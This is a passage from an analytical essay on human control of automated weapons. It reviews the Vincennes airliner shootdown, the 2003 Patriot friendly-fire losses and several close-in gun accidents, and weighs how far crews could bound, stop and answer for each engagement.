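Fogarty denied in his report that tracks were crossed, on the grounds that no two aircraft shared the track number 4131 on the data link. This does not settle the matter, because the problem Rogers described involved track number 4474.

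The timing is a better objection. Aegis dropped 4474 from the system 40 seconds after that operator selected it, so it was gone by about 10:23:45, roughly when the false reports of a descent began to reach Rogers. The coordinator who made those reports testified that he had noticed the number change, and the timeline does not show him calling up 4474 after *Manchester* reused it. The investigators could not recover what Rogers and his adviser did at their consoles, so nobody can check whether either of them made this mistake.

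The reused number probably explains some of the wrong speeds, and perhaps the early impression that the altitude was dropping. It explains much less about the shouted reports at the end, which seem more likely to have come from stress and a misheard range. The displays made it easy for everyone else to accept those reports.

### Whether the false report mattered

The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much any of this changed the outcome. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, arguing that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. It had come from a military airfield during a battle, was flying toward the ship, and did not answer. Crowe wrote that Rogers could suspect it "until proved otherwise", and that he never received such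 proof.

If Crowe was right, better displays might not have saved the airliner. But it is hard to see how the pilot could have proved that his aircraft was civilian. He was in the airway, sending the right kind of code and climbing. Crowe dismissed the airway and the code because an attacker could imitate them, and he noted that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. Beyond that, the pilot could have done little except answer a call that he probably did not hear, or happen to turn away. The rules required positive identification before a ship declared an aircraft hostile, unless the aircraft showed hostile intent. In practice, the order to assume that tracks from Iran were enemies left the pilot to prove otherwise, and the exception let the crew treat his silence as hostile intent.

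Crowe's argument probably goes too far, though. Rogers had already waited past the 20-mile point because one piece of evidence did not fit. He might have waited again if someone had told him that the aircraft was still climbing and that the Mode 2 reply had never reappeared. Fogarty similarly wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the information in the Aegis computer.

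### Whether a human error says anything about automation

That last finding supports an objection to using this case in an argument about autonomous weapons. The radar worked, the stored altitude was correct, and a person turned the key. Crowe noted that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". On this view, people disregarded correct data from the machine, and the case might even support giving the machine more authority.

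The objection is correct that this was not a case of automatic fire. One automatic rule on *Vincennes* would label a track as an assumed enemy only if it was flying above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots. Flight 655 was far below both limits, and a person labeled it under a written order. The ship's one working Phalanx gun was in automatic mode, but with "hold fire" on.

Automatic fire would have spared the airliner only under some firing rules. If Rogers had set Aegis to fire at any aircraft that came from Iran, flew toward the ship and got within 20 miles without a friendly reply, it would have shot down flight 655 more than a minute earlier than he did, even with accurate data. A rule that excluded climbing aircraft would have saved the airliner, but someone would have had to think of that beforehand.

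The ship's equipment was only partly right. The main computer recorded the track correctly, but the crew did not see that record as a whole. Their large screen did not show altitude, and small readouts gave it only as a number. A separate instrument on the ship was still set to receive signals from the runway, so it displayed a genuine signal from the wrong place. Fogarty recommended finding a way to make this instrument follow the selected track automatically.

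The F-14 label then made the error more convincing. One person had inferred the identification from one brief reply, but once an operator entered it, it appeared on the big display next to accurate radar data. Crist wrote that entering the aircraft into the system as an F-14 created a "positive, authoritative identification". Someone who looked at the screen afterward could not easily tell what the radar had measured from what a colleague had guessed.

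None of this forced the crew to fire. The adviser could have checked his readout, and one officer did suspect an airliner. But a design that gives operators the correct information only if they already suspect a mistake is a poor safeguard in a gunfight. The case is evidence about automated sensing and display, and about how much protection a human decision to fire provides when it depends on them. It provides little evidence about how often a weapon in automatic mode selects the wrong target.

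The *Vincennes* case bears most directly on the stoppable test. The crew could have halted the engagement. They had seven minutes between detecting the aircraft and turning the firing key, and Rogers knew of a possible threat for more than three and a half of them. He had already held fire once, and 17 seconds passed between the turn of the key and the launch. But the crew failed to recognize that the target was wrong. An officer a few feet away and sailors on another ship suspected the error, but their suspicions never persuaded the person with the key.

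The engagement also failed the bounded test, because the crew meant to shoot at a fighter and hit an airliner. The missiles hit the aircraft the crew targeted, so the limit that failed was identification, which the Navy had left to human judgment. Fogarty recommended design changes and no disciplinary action. The results of the correctable and answerable tests depend on what the Navy then did about the displays, the training and the people involved.

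## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The crew of *Vincennes* acted on a wrong altitude even though the ship's computer had recorded the right one. The Patriot shootdowns 15 years later, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, began with computer errors. American Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 because their screens wrongly showed incoming missiles, and three airmen died. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it.

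The Army brought Patriot to the war to stop ballistic missiles and gave it no role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that gives the Pentagon independent advice. The batteries could also fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The United States deployed up to 40 Patriot fire units, and four allies brought 22 more. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board counted eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

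### The Tornado

The first shootdown happened at 2:48 a.m. Kuwaiti time on 23 March. (British records give 22 March because it was not yet midnight in Greenwich.) The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was at about 17,900 feet when the missile hit, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry, which drew on the wreckage, the flight recorder, and statements from British and American witnesses. The battery's crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. They challenged it by IFF, got no reply, and fired.

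The inquiry describes no malfunction in the Patriot computer. The computer's criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a jet starting its descent toward an airfield met them. The board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq.

Broad criteria have some merit, because a battery that fails to recognize a missile coming at its radar may lose the radar and some of its crew. But with more than a thousand friendly sorties a day, broad criteria also meant more chances to mistake a jet for a missile, and the people running the batteries may not have known about this trade-off. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (Douglas, 2003), an information paper from the Army's air defense school, lists "minimal" knowledge of Patriot's start-up data, and of how it shaped the air battle,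 among the problems of the war.

The lack of an IFF reply was one of the features that suggested a missile, since missiles do not carry transponders. The crew then sent their own challenge and also got no reply, which largely repeated the same evidence. The board found that an encrypted Mode 4 reply would have prevented the missile label altogether, so a working transponder would have helped before anyone looked at the screen.

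The Tornado's ground crew tested Mode 4 before engine start, and it worked. The navigator checked the switches at the proper times. But the British board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF challenge during the mission. It concluded that the equipment had a fault the crew did not know about, most likely a power failure of a kind the cockpit warnings did not always show. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation by a Dallas television reporter who had lived with a Patriot battalion during the war, reports that other Patriot crews were first told the dead airmen were to blame. The board rejected the possibility that the navigator had switched the device off, by accident or on purpose.

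The battery had no backup for Mode 4 because it had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq also used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, but how much it mattered is uncertain because a power failure that disabled Mode 4 could also have disabled Mode 1.

The missing communications probably mattered more. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighboring battery. They had no data link and little idea of what else was in the sky. The board thought a fuller picture would have made the crew more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, the other Tornado's IFF was working. If the crew had seen two jets flying home together,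 with only one responding to IFF, they would have had good reason to doubt the system's label.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Cove gives three minutes between the classification and the destruction of the aircraft, and both figures can be right if the IFF check and the missile's flight took up the rest. The board found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Had this crew waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's path changed, which would probably have saved the aircraft. But they would have had to wait while what looked like a missile came at them, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms.

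US Central Command concluded that this crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, and investigators found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an item from DVIDS, the US military's media service. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it faulted the rules for doing too little to stop a battery from firing on a friendly aircraft that the computer had labeled a missile.

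The system mislabeled the aircraft as a missile, and the crew believed the label. Both errors followed from decisions by people who were not in the control station that night. They had set the classification criteria, written the engagement rules, planned the air routes without considering where the Patriot batteries were, and deployed a battery before its radios arrived. The weapon failed the bounded test because its users meant it to shoot at missiles and it shot down an aircraft. On the stoppable test, the crew could have held fire and had a minute to do so, but almost nothing on their screens or over the radio gave them a reason to.

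### The F-16

On Monday 24 March, a ground radar locked on to an F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to an American Patriot battery. Central Command announced the incident the next day, which may be why some accounts date it a day late. For example, a 2004 press article in the AI Incident Database dates it two days after the loss of the Tornado.

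Reports of the damage vary. According to Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery*, a Central Command spokesman said that the missile had damaged the radar. An unnamed defense official said it had knocked the radar out, according to a wire story that Dawn ran as *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003). The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that the shot disabled the battery. These accounts are fairly consistent, because a Patriot battery cannot fight without its single radar. Nobody was hurt, since the radar stood some distance from the crew.

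The Los Angeles Times also describes the battery as preparing to fire, but a radar lock does not prove that. The battery launched nothing, so the incident is not evidence about automatic fire. It is better evidence of how badly the two services were identifying each other. The Defense Science Board says the aircraft fired on what the pilot believed was an enemy missile system. By coincidence, the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon a Patriot computer had misclassified the Tornado as the day before.

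Pilots had become afraid of Patriot by then. One F-16 pilot was unapologetic about the damaged battery, saying, "That's one radar they can't target us with any more." An article on the website Trench Art, drawing on the analyst Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, reports that aircrews dodged, dropped chaff (metal strips that confuse radar) and called airborne controllers to get a battery to break its lock. So aircrews were doing some of the work of stopping the weapon.

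### The F/A-18

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was near Karbala, flying one of two Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. A Patriot battery launched two missiles and killed him. The other jet survived.

Central Command took more than 20 months to release a summary of its findings. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the command's finding that a Patriot battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command center, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front made the same mistake and decided that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was protecting. With each report, operators at all three sites grew "increasingly confident" that they were watching one real missile.

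Riggs had left the second battery, Echo, before the shootdown, and he relies on unnamed Army sources for what its crew saw. They told him that the symbol on Echo's screens looked unlike any false missile the crew had seen before. It indicated that several batteries were tracking the target, and the system showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at Echo's position.

Hawley gives a different account of how the incident began. He says electromagnetic interference between radars created a false ballistic missile track and the F/A-18 happened to be nearby, so the system did not mistake the jet itself for a missile. His earlier article in the Armed Forces Journal, *Not by widgets alone* (2011), instead describes the jet as "misclassified as a tactical ballistic missile".

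The difference matters because an aircraft flies far more slowly than a ballistic missile. The Post notes that Central Command's summary did not explain how anyone could confuse the two. A false track explains the confusion more easily, since interference can create a track with a speed that matches no aircraft in the area.

In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of Patriot, suggested how this could happen. A radar measures distance by timing its own echoes. If two similar radars in the same mode are tracking one aircraft, the first may receive an echo of the second one's pulse and process it as its own. If the timing is off by ten microseconds, light travels three kilometers in that time, and since the radar calculates distance for an out-and-back trip, it places the object 1.5 kilometers from where it really is.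 If the timing error keeps growing, the false object also appears to move faster than the real one.

Postol called this a guess, and nothing public confirms it. If he was right, the two accounts can be partly reconciled, because the jet would have been the source of the false track. Agreement among several batteries would also have been weak evidence of a real missile. Operators naturally believed a track that more than one radar detected, but on his theory the false track arose because several radars were close together.

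Riggs reports that Echo's crew could have pressed a tab on the console to see more data on the target, including its speed, but that the missiles launched before anyone checked. Whether checking would have saved White depends on which account is right. The speed should have shown that the target wasn't a missile if the track was his jet, but might have looked right for a missile if the track was a product of interference.

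A second crew's experience suggests that checking was worthwhile. About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery was watching the other F/A-18 as an unknown aircraft when its symbol suddenly changed to that of a ballistic missile. Alpha had orders to launch. But it was farther back and had more time, and according to Riggs's sources, its officers waited to look at the flight data and did not fire.

Investigators could not replay these events as they had replayed the *Vincennes* tapes. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working. Soldiers had complained that the recorders often broke down and that spare parts were scarce. The Defense Science Board also says there is often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

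### How "ready" came to mean "fire"

After the Tornado shootdown, some Patriot units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby as a safeguard, so that the computer could select a target but not fire at it. Hawley writes that commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any engagement. The second shootdown happened while this safeguard was in use.

When the missile track appeared, the tactical director at the battalion's command center ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director wanted the batteries prepared to shoot but had not decided to shoot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the computer already had a target that met its conditions, so the system fired once a launcher became available. The director either did not know the batteries were in that mode or forgot it under pressure.

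The same order has different effects depending on the mode:

| Mode | Launchers on standby | After "bring your launchers to ready" |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | The system recommends an engagement but cannot fire | The system still waits for a person to authorize the shot |
| Automatic | The system selects a target but cannot fire | The system fires unless a person stops it |

In semi-automatic mode, operators decide separately whether to make the system ready and whether to fire. When the system was on standby in automatic mode, making it ready also allowed it to fire, even if the operators did not intend it to.

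The safeguard had another weakness. Standby did little while the sky was empty, because the computer had nothing to fire at. Crews took the launchers off standby mainly because a target had appeared. They therefore removed the block when it was the only thing preventing a launch, and a false target would make them do so just as surely as a real one. The second look at the target had to come before the order to leave standby, but the person giving that order believed the look would come afterward.

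The safeguard also worked only if the director, who was not with the batteries, knew which mode they were in. The Army later replaced standby with a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement.

Central Command's summary casts some doubt on Hawley's version. As the Post reports it, the command center "ordered that two missiles be launched", which sounds like a deliberate decision. If it was, standby worked as commanders wanted. A person took a second look, believed the label and approved the shot, so the failure was one of judgment. If Hawley is right, nobody decided to fire. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten version of an NBC News story, says the inquiry also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the summary gave no details.

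Hawley's version seems more likely. His team spent months in 2004 reviewing the shootdowns and interviewing people who knew about them. Riggs, working from his own sources, also reports an order to bring the launchers up, which he says "cocked the gun" for an automated launch. The summary may have described the order by its result. The director's intention is less certain, since only Hawley gives a detailed account of it.

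The director had one more chance to stop the engagement, by aborting the missiles in flight. The Army's board of inquiry thought the director had enough evidence to do so and recommended a formal reprimand from a general. Hawley calls that hindsight. According to Riggs, the screens showed the target destroyed within seconds of the launch, and the crews were euphoric because they thought they had survived an attack. The board may have had evidence that it never published, but it is hard to see from the public record what would have prompted anyone to abort. Central Command eventually said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

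If Hawley is right about the order, the engagement failed the stoppable test in a different way from the Tornado engagement. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado knew that they were about to fire and had no reason to hold back. The director near Karbala was being somewhat cautious, but the order meant to prepare a shot released it. People cannot halt an engagement in time if they do not know which of their actions will start it.

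The last part of the sequence bears on the bounded test. Patriot's newer interceptor, the PAC-3, turns on its own seeker near the target so that it can hit the target directly. According to Hawley, the seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18. He attributes this to White being in the wrong place at the wrong time. If Postol's guess is right, luck played a smaller part, because the echo that created the false track would have come from the direction of White's jet.

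In the F/A-18 shootdown, the Patriot hit something other than the object its crew thought it was engaging. On *Vincennes*, the missiles at least went to the aircraft that the captain had chosen. The Patriot interceptor's seeker determined what it hit after the last human had acted, and the limits people had set on the ground did not apply to the seeker. Tighter classification criteria might have saved the Tornado, but they would have helped the F/A-18 only if they had rejected the false track, because rules about tracks could not stop the seeker from homing in on a jet.

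### IFF, automation and trust

The Defense Science Board, whose full report is classified, named three shortfalls in its public summary. The first was in identification friend or foe (IFF). The board wrote that Mode 4 "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. It added that with so many aircraft and batteries in one war, even very unlikely failures could end in a shootdown.

That finding fits the Tornado well, although the fault there was in one aircraft's equipment. It fits the F/A-18 less well, because an IFF reply identifies only the object that sent it. If the missile on the screen was a product of interference, there would have been no reply from the false track even with White's transponder working perfectly. Fixing Mode 4 was worth doing in any case, but it might not have prevented both shootdowns.

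The second shortfall was communication between air defense systems. The board wrote that Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar aircraft were a long way from routinely sharing and matching their tracks, contrary to what people tend to assume, and that a battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone". This explains much of the Tornado case, where the Patriot crew had only one radio relay. It does not explain the F/A-18 case, where the stations were in contact and talked each other into the mistake. More sharing would have helped there only if it had brought in a different kind of evidence, such as an airborne radar's view of two Navy jets going home.

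The third was the way Patriot operated. Its protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board thought heavy missile attacks would require such a design. In Iraq, however, Patriot faced nine missiles among some 41,000 friendly sorties, and the board recommended giving operators more control, which would mean changing the software, displays and training.

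The Army Research Laboratory reached a similar conclusion by studying the crews. In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's air defense chief, asked the laboratory how soldiers could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team at the laboratory gave two main explanations. The first was "undisciplined automation": designers had automated every function they could and left the operators to watch and override. The second was automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

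In the Armed Forces Journal, Hawley says the team took care not to blame the crews too much, because they had done what the Army trained them to do. He traces the problem to earlier decisions by engineers, trainers and commanders. The Army's own board of inquiry more bluntly criticized Patriot's developers and users for their "fascination with and blind faith in technology". *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) traces the problem further back, to a procurement process that gave operators little say until the software was nearly finished.

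"Blind faith" does not quite describe Echo Battery, though, because its soldiers knew they had good reason to doubt the system. Riggs watched their battalion struggle with false missile tracks before the invasion, and the soldiers were trying to learn how to tell them from real ones. They seem to have believed the track on 2 April because it passed the tests they had improvised: it looked different from the earlier false ones, and other stations confirmed it. They still relied too much on the machine, since the confirmation came from the same kind of radar and software. Crews needed an independent way to check, and telling them to be more skeptical would not have given them one.

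The next day, according to Riggs's sources, Echo's screens showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command center and had the authority to shoot on its own. Its officers no longer trusted the system and held their fire. The sources believe the tracks were friendly aircraft, but if one had been a missile, Echo would have let it through.

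## Accidents with close-in guns

Echo Battery's officers could hold their fire because they had time to question what their screens showed. The crew of a close-in gun has a few seconds at most, and almost none once the gun starts shooting. According to NavWeaps, the early Phalanx fired 3,000 rounds a minute and could fire in bursts of 60 or 100. At that rate, the bursts last 1.2 and 2 seconds. Someone who needs a second or two to realize that the gun is firing at the wrong target will usually reach the switch too late, so crews have to exercise almost all their control before the gun fires.

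### El Paso and Iwo Jima, 1989

On 11 October 1989, the US cargo ship *El Paso* and the amphibious assault ship *Iwo Jima* were taking part in a gunnery exercise about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. Fire from *El Paso*'s Phalanx gun hit *Iwo Jima*, killing its navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injuring another sailor. At first the Navy could not say whether rounds or shrapnel had struck the two men.

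Many websites now repeat the account that the gun shot down a target drone and then fired again at the falling wreck, with *Iwo Jima* behind it. No inquiry report seems to be public, so this account deserves some caution, and it is not clear which mode the gun was in. But the account is plausible, because Phalanx does not identify its targets, and a falling drone that is still moving toward the ship could count as a threat.

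If that version is right, the gun fired at the correct target, but nobody had kept a friendly ship out of the space behind the drone. The naval gun fires solid metal rounds, which keep going if they miss, so the danger extends beyond the gun's effective range. NavWeaps gives Phalanx a maximum effective range of about 1,500 meters, but a round fired at 45 degrees travels about 5,500 meters.

The accident is also easy to overlook. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Casualties*, a list of accidental Navy and Marine Corps deaths, has several entries for 1989 but none for Kirtley. Its compilers say the list is based on incomplete sources.

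### Jarrett and Missouri, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile at a group of warships that were shelling Faylakah Island, near Kuwait. The battleship *Missouri* launched chaff, and the British destroyer *Gloucester* shot the missile down. The American frigate *Jarrett*, two to three miles from *Missouri*, had its Phalanx in automatic mode, and the gun fired a burst at the chaff.

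*Missouri*'s former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the battleship. All but one bounced off, and the other went through thin metal and a guest berth without hurting anyone. His recollection appears in GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, part of a Defense Department study of troops' exposure to depleted uranium. The study did not investigate the gun, and its only explanation is that the Phalanx "malfunctioned" "for some reason".

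"Malfunctioned" may be the wrong word. Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm* credits chaff and flares with confusing the Silkworm. The same chaff might have drawn fire from a radar-guided gun that was working properly.

Some evidence points the other way. *Missouri*'s crew switched its four Phalanx guns from standby to automatic engagement during the attack, according to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*. None of them fired, so only one of the five guns in automatic mode near the same chaff shot at it. This suggests that the cause was particular to *Jarrett*'s gun or to the frigate's position, though the comparison cannot show which.

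Either way, the gun fired at the wrong target, and a friendly ship happened to be behind it. The missile was out of the gun's range.

### Yugiri and the A-6, 1996

In June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, an American A-6E attack jet was towing a target past the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* so that the ship's crew could practice with their Phalanx guns. One of the guns hit the jet in clear weather, and both airmen ejected. *Yugiri* sent a boat to pick them up, and the pilot needed surgery for cuts to his face.

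Officials disagreed about how far the target was behind the jet. American officials said about 2.5 miles, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. A senior Japanese defense official said the cable was only 100 yards long, according to The Seattle Times' *Japanese Navy Shoots Down U.S. Military Jet By Mistake* (1996), although the usual distance is up to three miles.

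The difference in cable length affects whether the crew could have waited for the jet to pass before firing. The jet was flying at 340 knots (175 meters per second), so a target on a 2.5-mile cable would have passed any given point 23 seconds after it, which is plenty of time to wait. On a 100-yard cable, the target would have followed half a second behind, and the gun fires about 25 rounds in that time.

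At first, a Japanese official said mechanical failure might have been a cause, and others said the gun was "supposed to be programmed" so that it could not shoot down the plane, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *JAPAN ACCIDENTALLY DOWNS U.S. FIGHTER* (1996). But in October the official inquiry found that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before anyone contacted the plane to confirm its position, and it faulted the captain for not catching the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *HUMAN ERROR CITED IN DOWNING OF NAVY PLANE BY JAPANESE* (1996).

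The explanation that the order was given too early is most plausible if the cable was the longer length. When the jet was close to the ship, a target 2.5 miles behind it would have been far outside the gun's effective range, so the gun could have hit only the jet.

This finding arguably counts in favor of governability. If the inquiry was right, no hidden fault made the gun fire, and the crew could have avoided the accident by waiting for the pilot to report that he was clear. The Defense Agency reported its findings in less than five months and blamed two identifiable officers, who were to face discipline. A Japanese vice admiral had already apologized in person to the pilot's wife, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Pilot’s Wife Gets Japanese Apology*. This is a fairly good result on the answerable test.

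The incident does poorly on the bounded and stoppable tests. The order to fire was the human control over the gun, and it failed. The captain, who was the second check, failed too. The gunnery officer presumably meant "fire at the target", but an order to fire does not restrict a Phalanx to the object the officer has in mind. If anyone had programmed the gun to spare the plane, that protection also failed, and the reported findings do not explain this.

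The accident also happened under about the easiest conditions a crew could hope for, with good visibility, no enemy, and a plane they were expecting. Blaming the officer is fair, but it doesn't show that the weapon is governable, because a navy has to govern the gun and its crew together. If a gun is safe only when nobody gives an order 20 seconds early, it needs another safeguard to block such an order.

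### Lohatla, 2007

The deadliest of the four accidents is the one people most often describe as a machine out of control. On 12 October 2007, a 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured others at the South African army's training center at Lohatla. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), published the next day, described a "wildly swinging computerised" gun that fired hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty, while an officer risked her life trying to stop it.

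The official account, given by the defense minister, Lekota (2007), in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, is quite different. He said eight guns stood in a row, 20 meters apart, and fired at targets on the ground. All were on manual, meaning the crews aimed each gun and then clamped its barrels in place. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, it swung all the way to the left, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots along the line in under a second. Lekota reported 15 injured.

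Other reports of his account to parliament give different figures for the burst. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) gives its length as an eighth of a second, which can hardly be right, because a single barrel would have had to fire more than 7,000 rounds a minute. In *Software acquitted*, Engelbrecht (2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. In all of these versions, the crews to the left had no real chance to react.

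A military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, a broken connection between the lever that selects hand or motor drive and the gearbox that turns the gun, according to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*. The board's technical committee found that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. The police also found a mechanical cause, and both inquiries ruled out negligence and software as causes.

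Richard Young, who ran a defense technology company, did not accept this. He told Engelbrecht he was sure there had been negligence, because the information he had suggested that the gun's end-stops were missing. End-stops are physical barriers that stop a gun from turning beyond a set arc, and Young said they would also have cut the power to the mount. He had earlier also raised the possibility of a software fault. He told ITWeb that he had heard of a warning from Oerlikon that the gun was not designed for fully automatic control, and that South Africa had automated it anyway, without the manufacturer's help, while under an arms embargo.

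The software theory is weak if the gun really was on manual. The claim about missing end-stops is stronger, and it does not contradict the board, because a broken connection could have made the gun swing and missing end-stops could have let it swing so far. Whether they were missing is hard to establish, because the government did not publish the full report at the time. A spokesman said its release was unlikely, according to Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008). After Lindiwe Sisulu became minister, an opposition politician was still asking about the pins that limit the gun's firing area, in a statement on Politicsweb, *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*.

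Jim O'Halloran, an air defense specialist at the publisher Jane's, suspected a different mechanical fault, a jammed shell that set off other ammunition. In Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007), he calls it a tragic accident but "not a robot gone out of control." He was right about that, because on the official account no sensor or computer chose a target. Lohatla is evidence about the machinery that turns and fires these guns and should not count as a case of automatic engagement.

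### The limits on close-in guns

Armed forces do put limits on close-in guns, and each accident shows a different kind of gap in them.

| Accident | Type of failure | A limit that might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| *El Paso*, 1989 | Correct target, with a friendly ship in the line of fire (probably) | A firing sector that excluded the other ship |
| *Jarrett*, 1991 | Wrong target | A sector that excluded *Missouri*, or a hold on fire until the missile came within range |
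| *Yugiri*, 1996 | Order given too early | A hold on fire until the pilot reported clear |
| Lohatla, 2007 | Mechanical fault | Physical stops on the mount |

A close-in gun's short range is a built-in limit on the harm it can do. A gun that is reliable only within 1,500 meters cannot shoot down an airliner 10 miles away, as *Vincennes* did with missiles. Short range also helped *Missouri*, which was more than 3,000 meters from *Jarrett*, so the rounds had lost most of their energy when they arrived. But stray rounds can still hit something beyond 1,500 meters, and friendly ships often sail close together.

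According to NavWeaps, the army version of Phalanx fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves in the air, to reduce the risk that stray rounds pose to civilians and friendly troops around the base.

Firing sectors limit the directions in which a gun can shoot. A Phalanx mount can turn about 150 degrees to either side, which leaves a blind arc of about 60 degrees. Lekota explained that in the Oerlikon gun's "electric" mode, a computer keeps the barrels within preset boundaries, while in manual mode the crew relies on the clamp. The gun at Lohatla was in manual mode, the less automated setting, so it did not have the computer's boundaries, although nobody has shown that those boundaries would have held after the connection broke. Physical stops are more dependable against such a fault because they do not rely on the parts that failed.

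Sectors are harder to use at sea because the ships move. Seen from two miles away, a ship as long as *Missouri* (270 meters) takes up at most five degrees of the horizon, so excluding it would reduce the gun's coverage very little. But if one ship crosses the other's view at 20 knots, its bearing changes by about ten degrees in a minute, so someone has to keep updating the sector during an attack. A missile aimed at the excluded ship may well also arrive from that direction.

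Hold-fire controls let a gun track a target without shooting, and *Vincennes* had its working Phalanx set this way in 1988. Crews can also keep the gun on standby and switch to automatic mode only when they expect an attack, as *Missouri*'s crew did. Standby is probably the most useful limit, because it rules out automatic fire at passing aircraft for most of a ship's life.

It did not help *Jarrett*, however, because the crew had good reason to expect a missile. Crews turn on automatic fire during an attack, when nearby ships are also filling the air with chaff and their own missiles. Crews therefore lift the limit when there are the most things to shoot by mistake. The Patriot crews who left standby when a target appeared had a similar problem.

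Holding the gun back can also lead to deaths. When an Iraqi jet attacked the frigate *Stark* in 1987, the crew put its Phalanx on standby about a minute before the first missile hit, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *stark report*. The ship also never turned to a position from which the gun could fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. The attack killed 37 sailors, and the Navy reprimanded the captain and the weapons officer. A captain who remembers *Stark* has a strong reason to switch the gun to automatic early.

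### Gravely, 2024

In January 2024, the destroyer *Gravely* used its Phalanx gun as intended, shooting down a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile that had come within a mile of the ship in the Red Sea. No damage or injuries resulted, according to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*, which relies on CNN's reporting and US Central Command. American destroyers had been intercepting such missiles at eight miles or more, and this was the first time in the campaign that one needed its close-in gun.

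A missile a mile away, flying at an assumed 300 meters per second, would hit in five or six seconds. A crew could check little in that time, so the *Gravely* case is good evidence for having a gun that can react faster than people. It also passes the bounded test, because the gun hit the kind of target its users intended and nothing else.

The *Gravely* shootdown is much weaker evidence that the crew could have stopped a mistake. The target was a real missile, so nobody needed to stop the gun. A defense official declined to discuss how the ship shot the missile down, and it is not publicly known whether the gun was in automatic mode or a person authorized the burst.

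## Whether human supervision amounted to control

People were on duty at every weapon described so far, and armed forces often cite their presence as proof that a human being was in charge. A crew running a weapon in automatic mode has supervisory control, meaning that they monitor an automated process and step in when needed but do not operate it directly. Hawley writes that for roughly 20 years the US military had to keep systems such as Patriot under "positive human control", a phrase that nobody clearly defined. In his experience, officials thought they had met this requirement if there was a "warm body" at the console. (The 1987 law he cites covers only defenses that hit ballistic missiles early in flight, so it may never have applied to Patriot.)

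A person at the console may still be unable to stop a mistake. Some researchers think air defense crews are normally in this position. Others think this matters less than it seems, because people exercise most of their control before an engagement begins.

### How control can be "meaningless"

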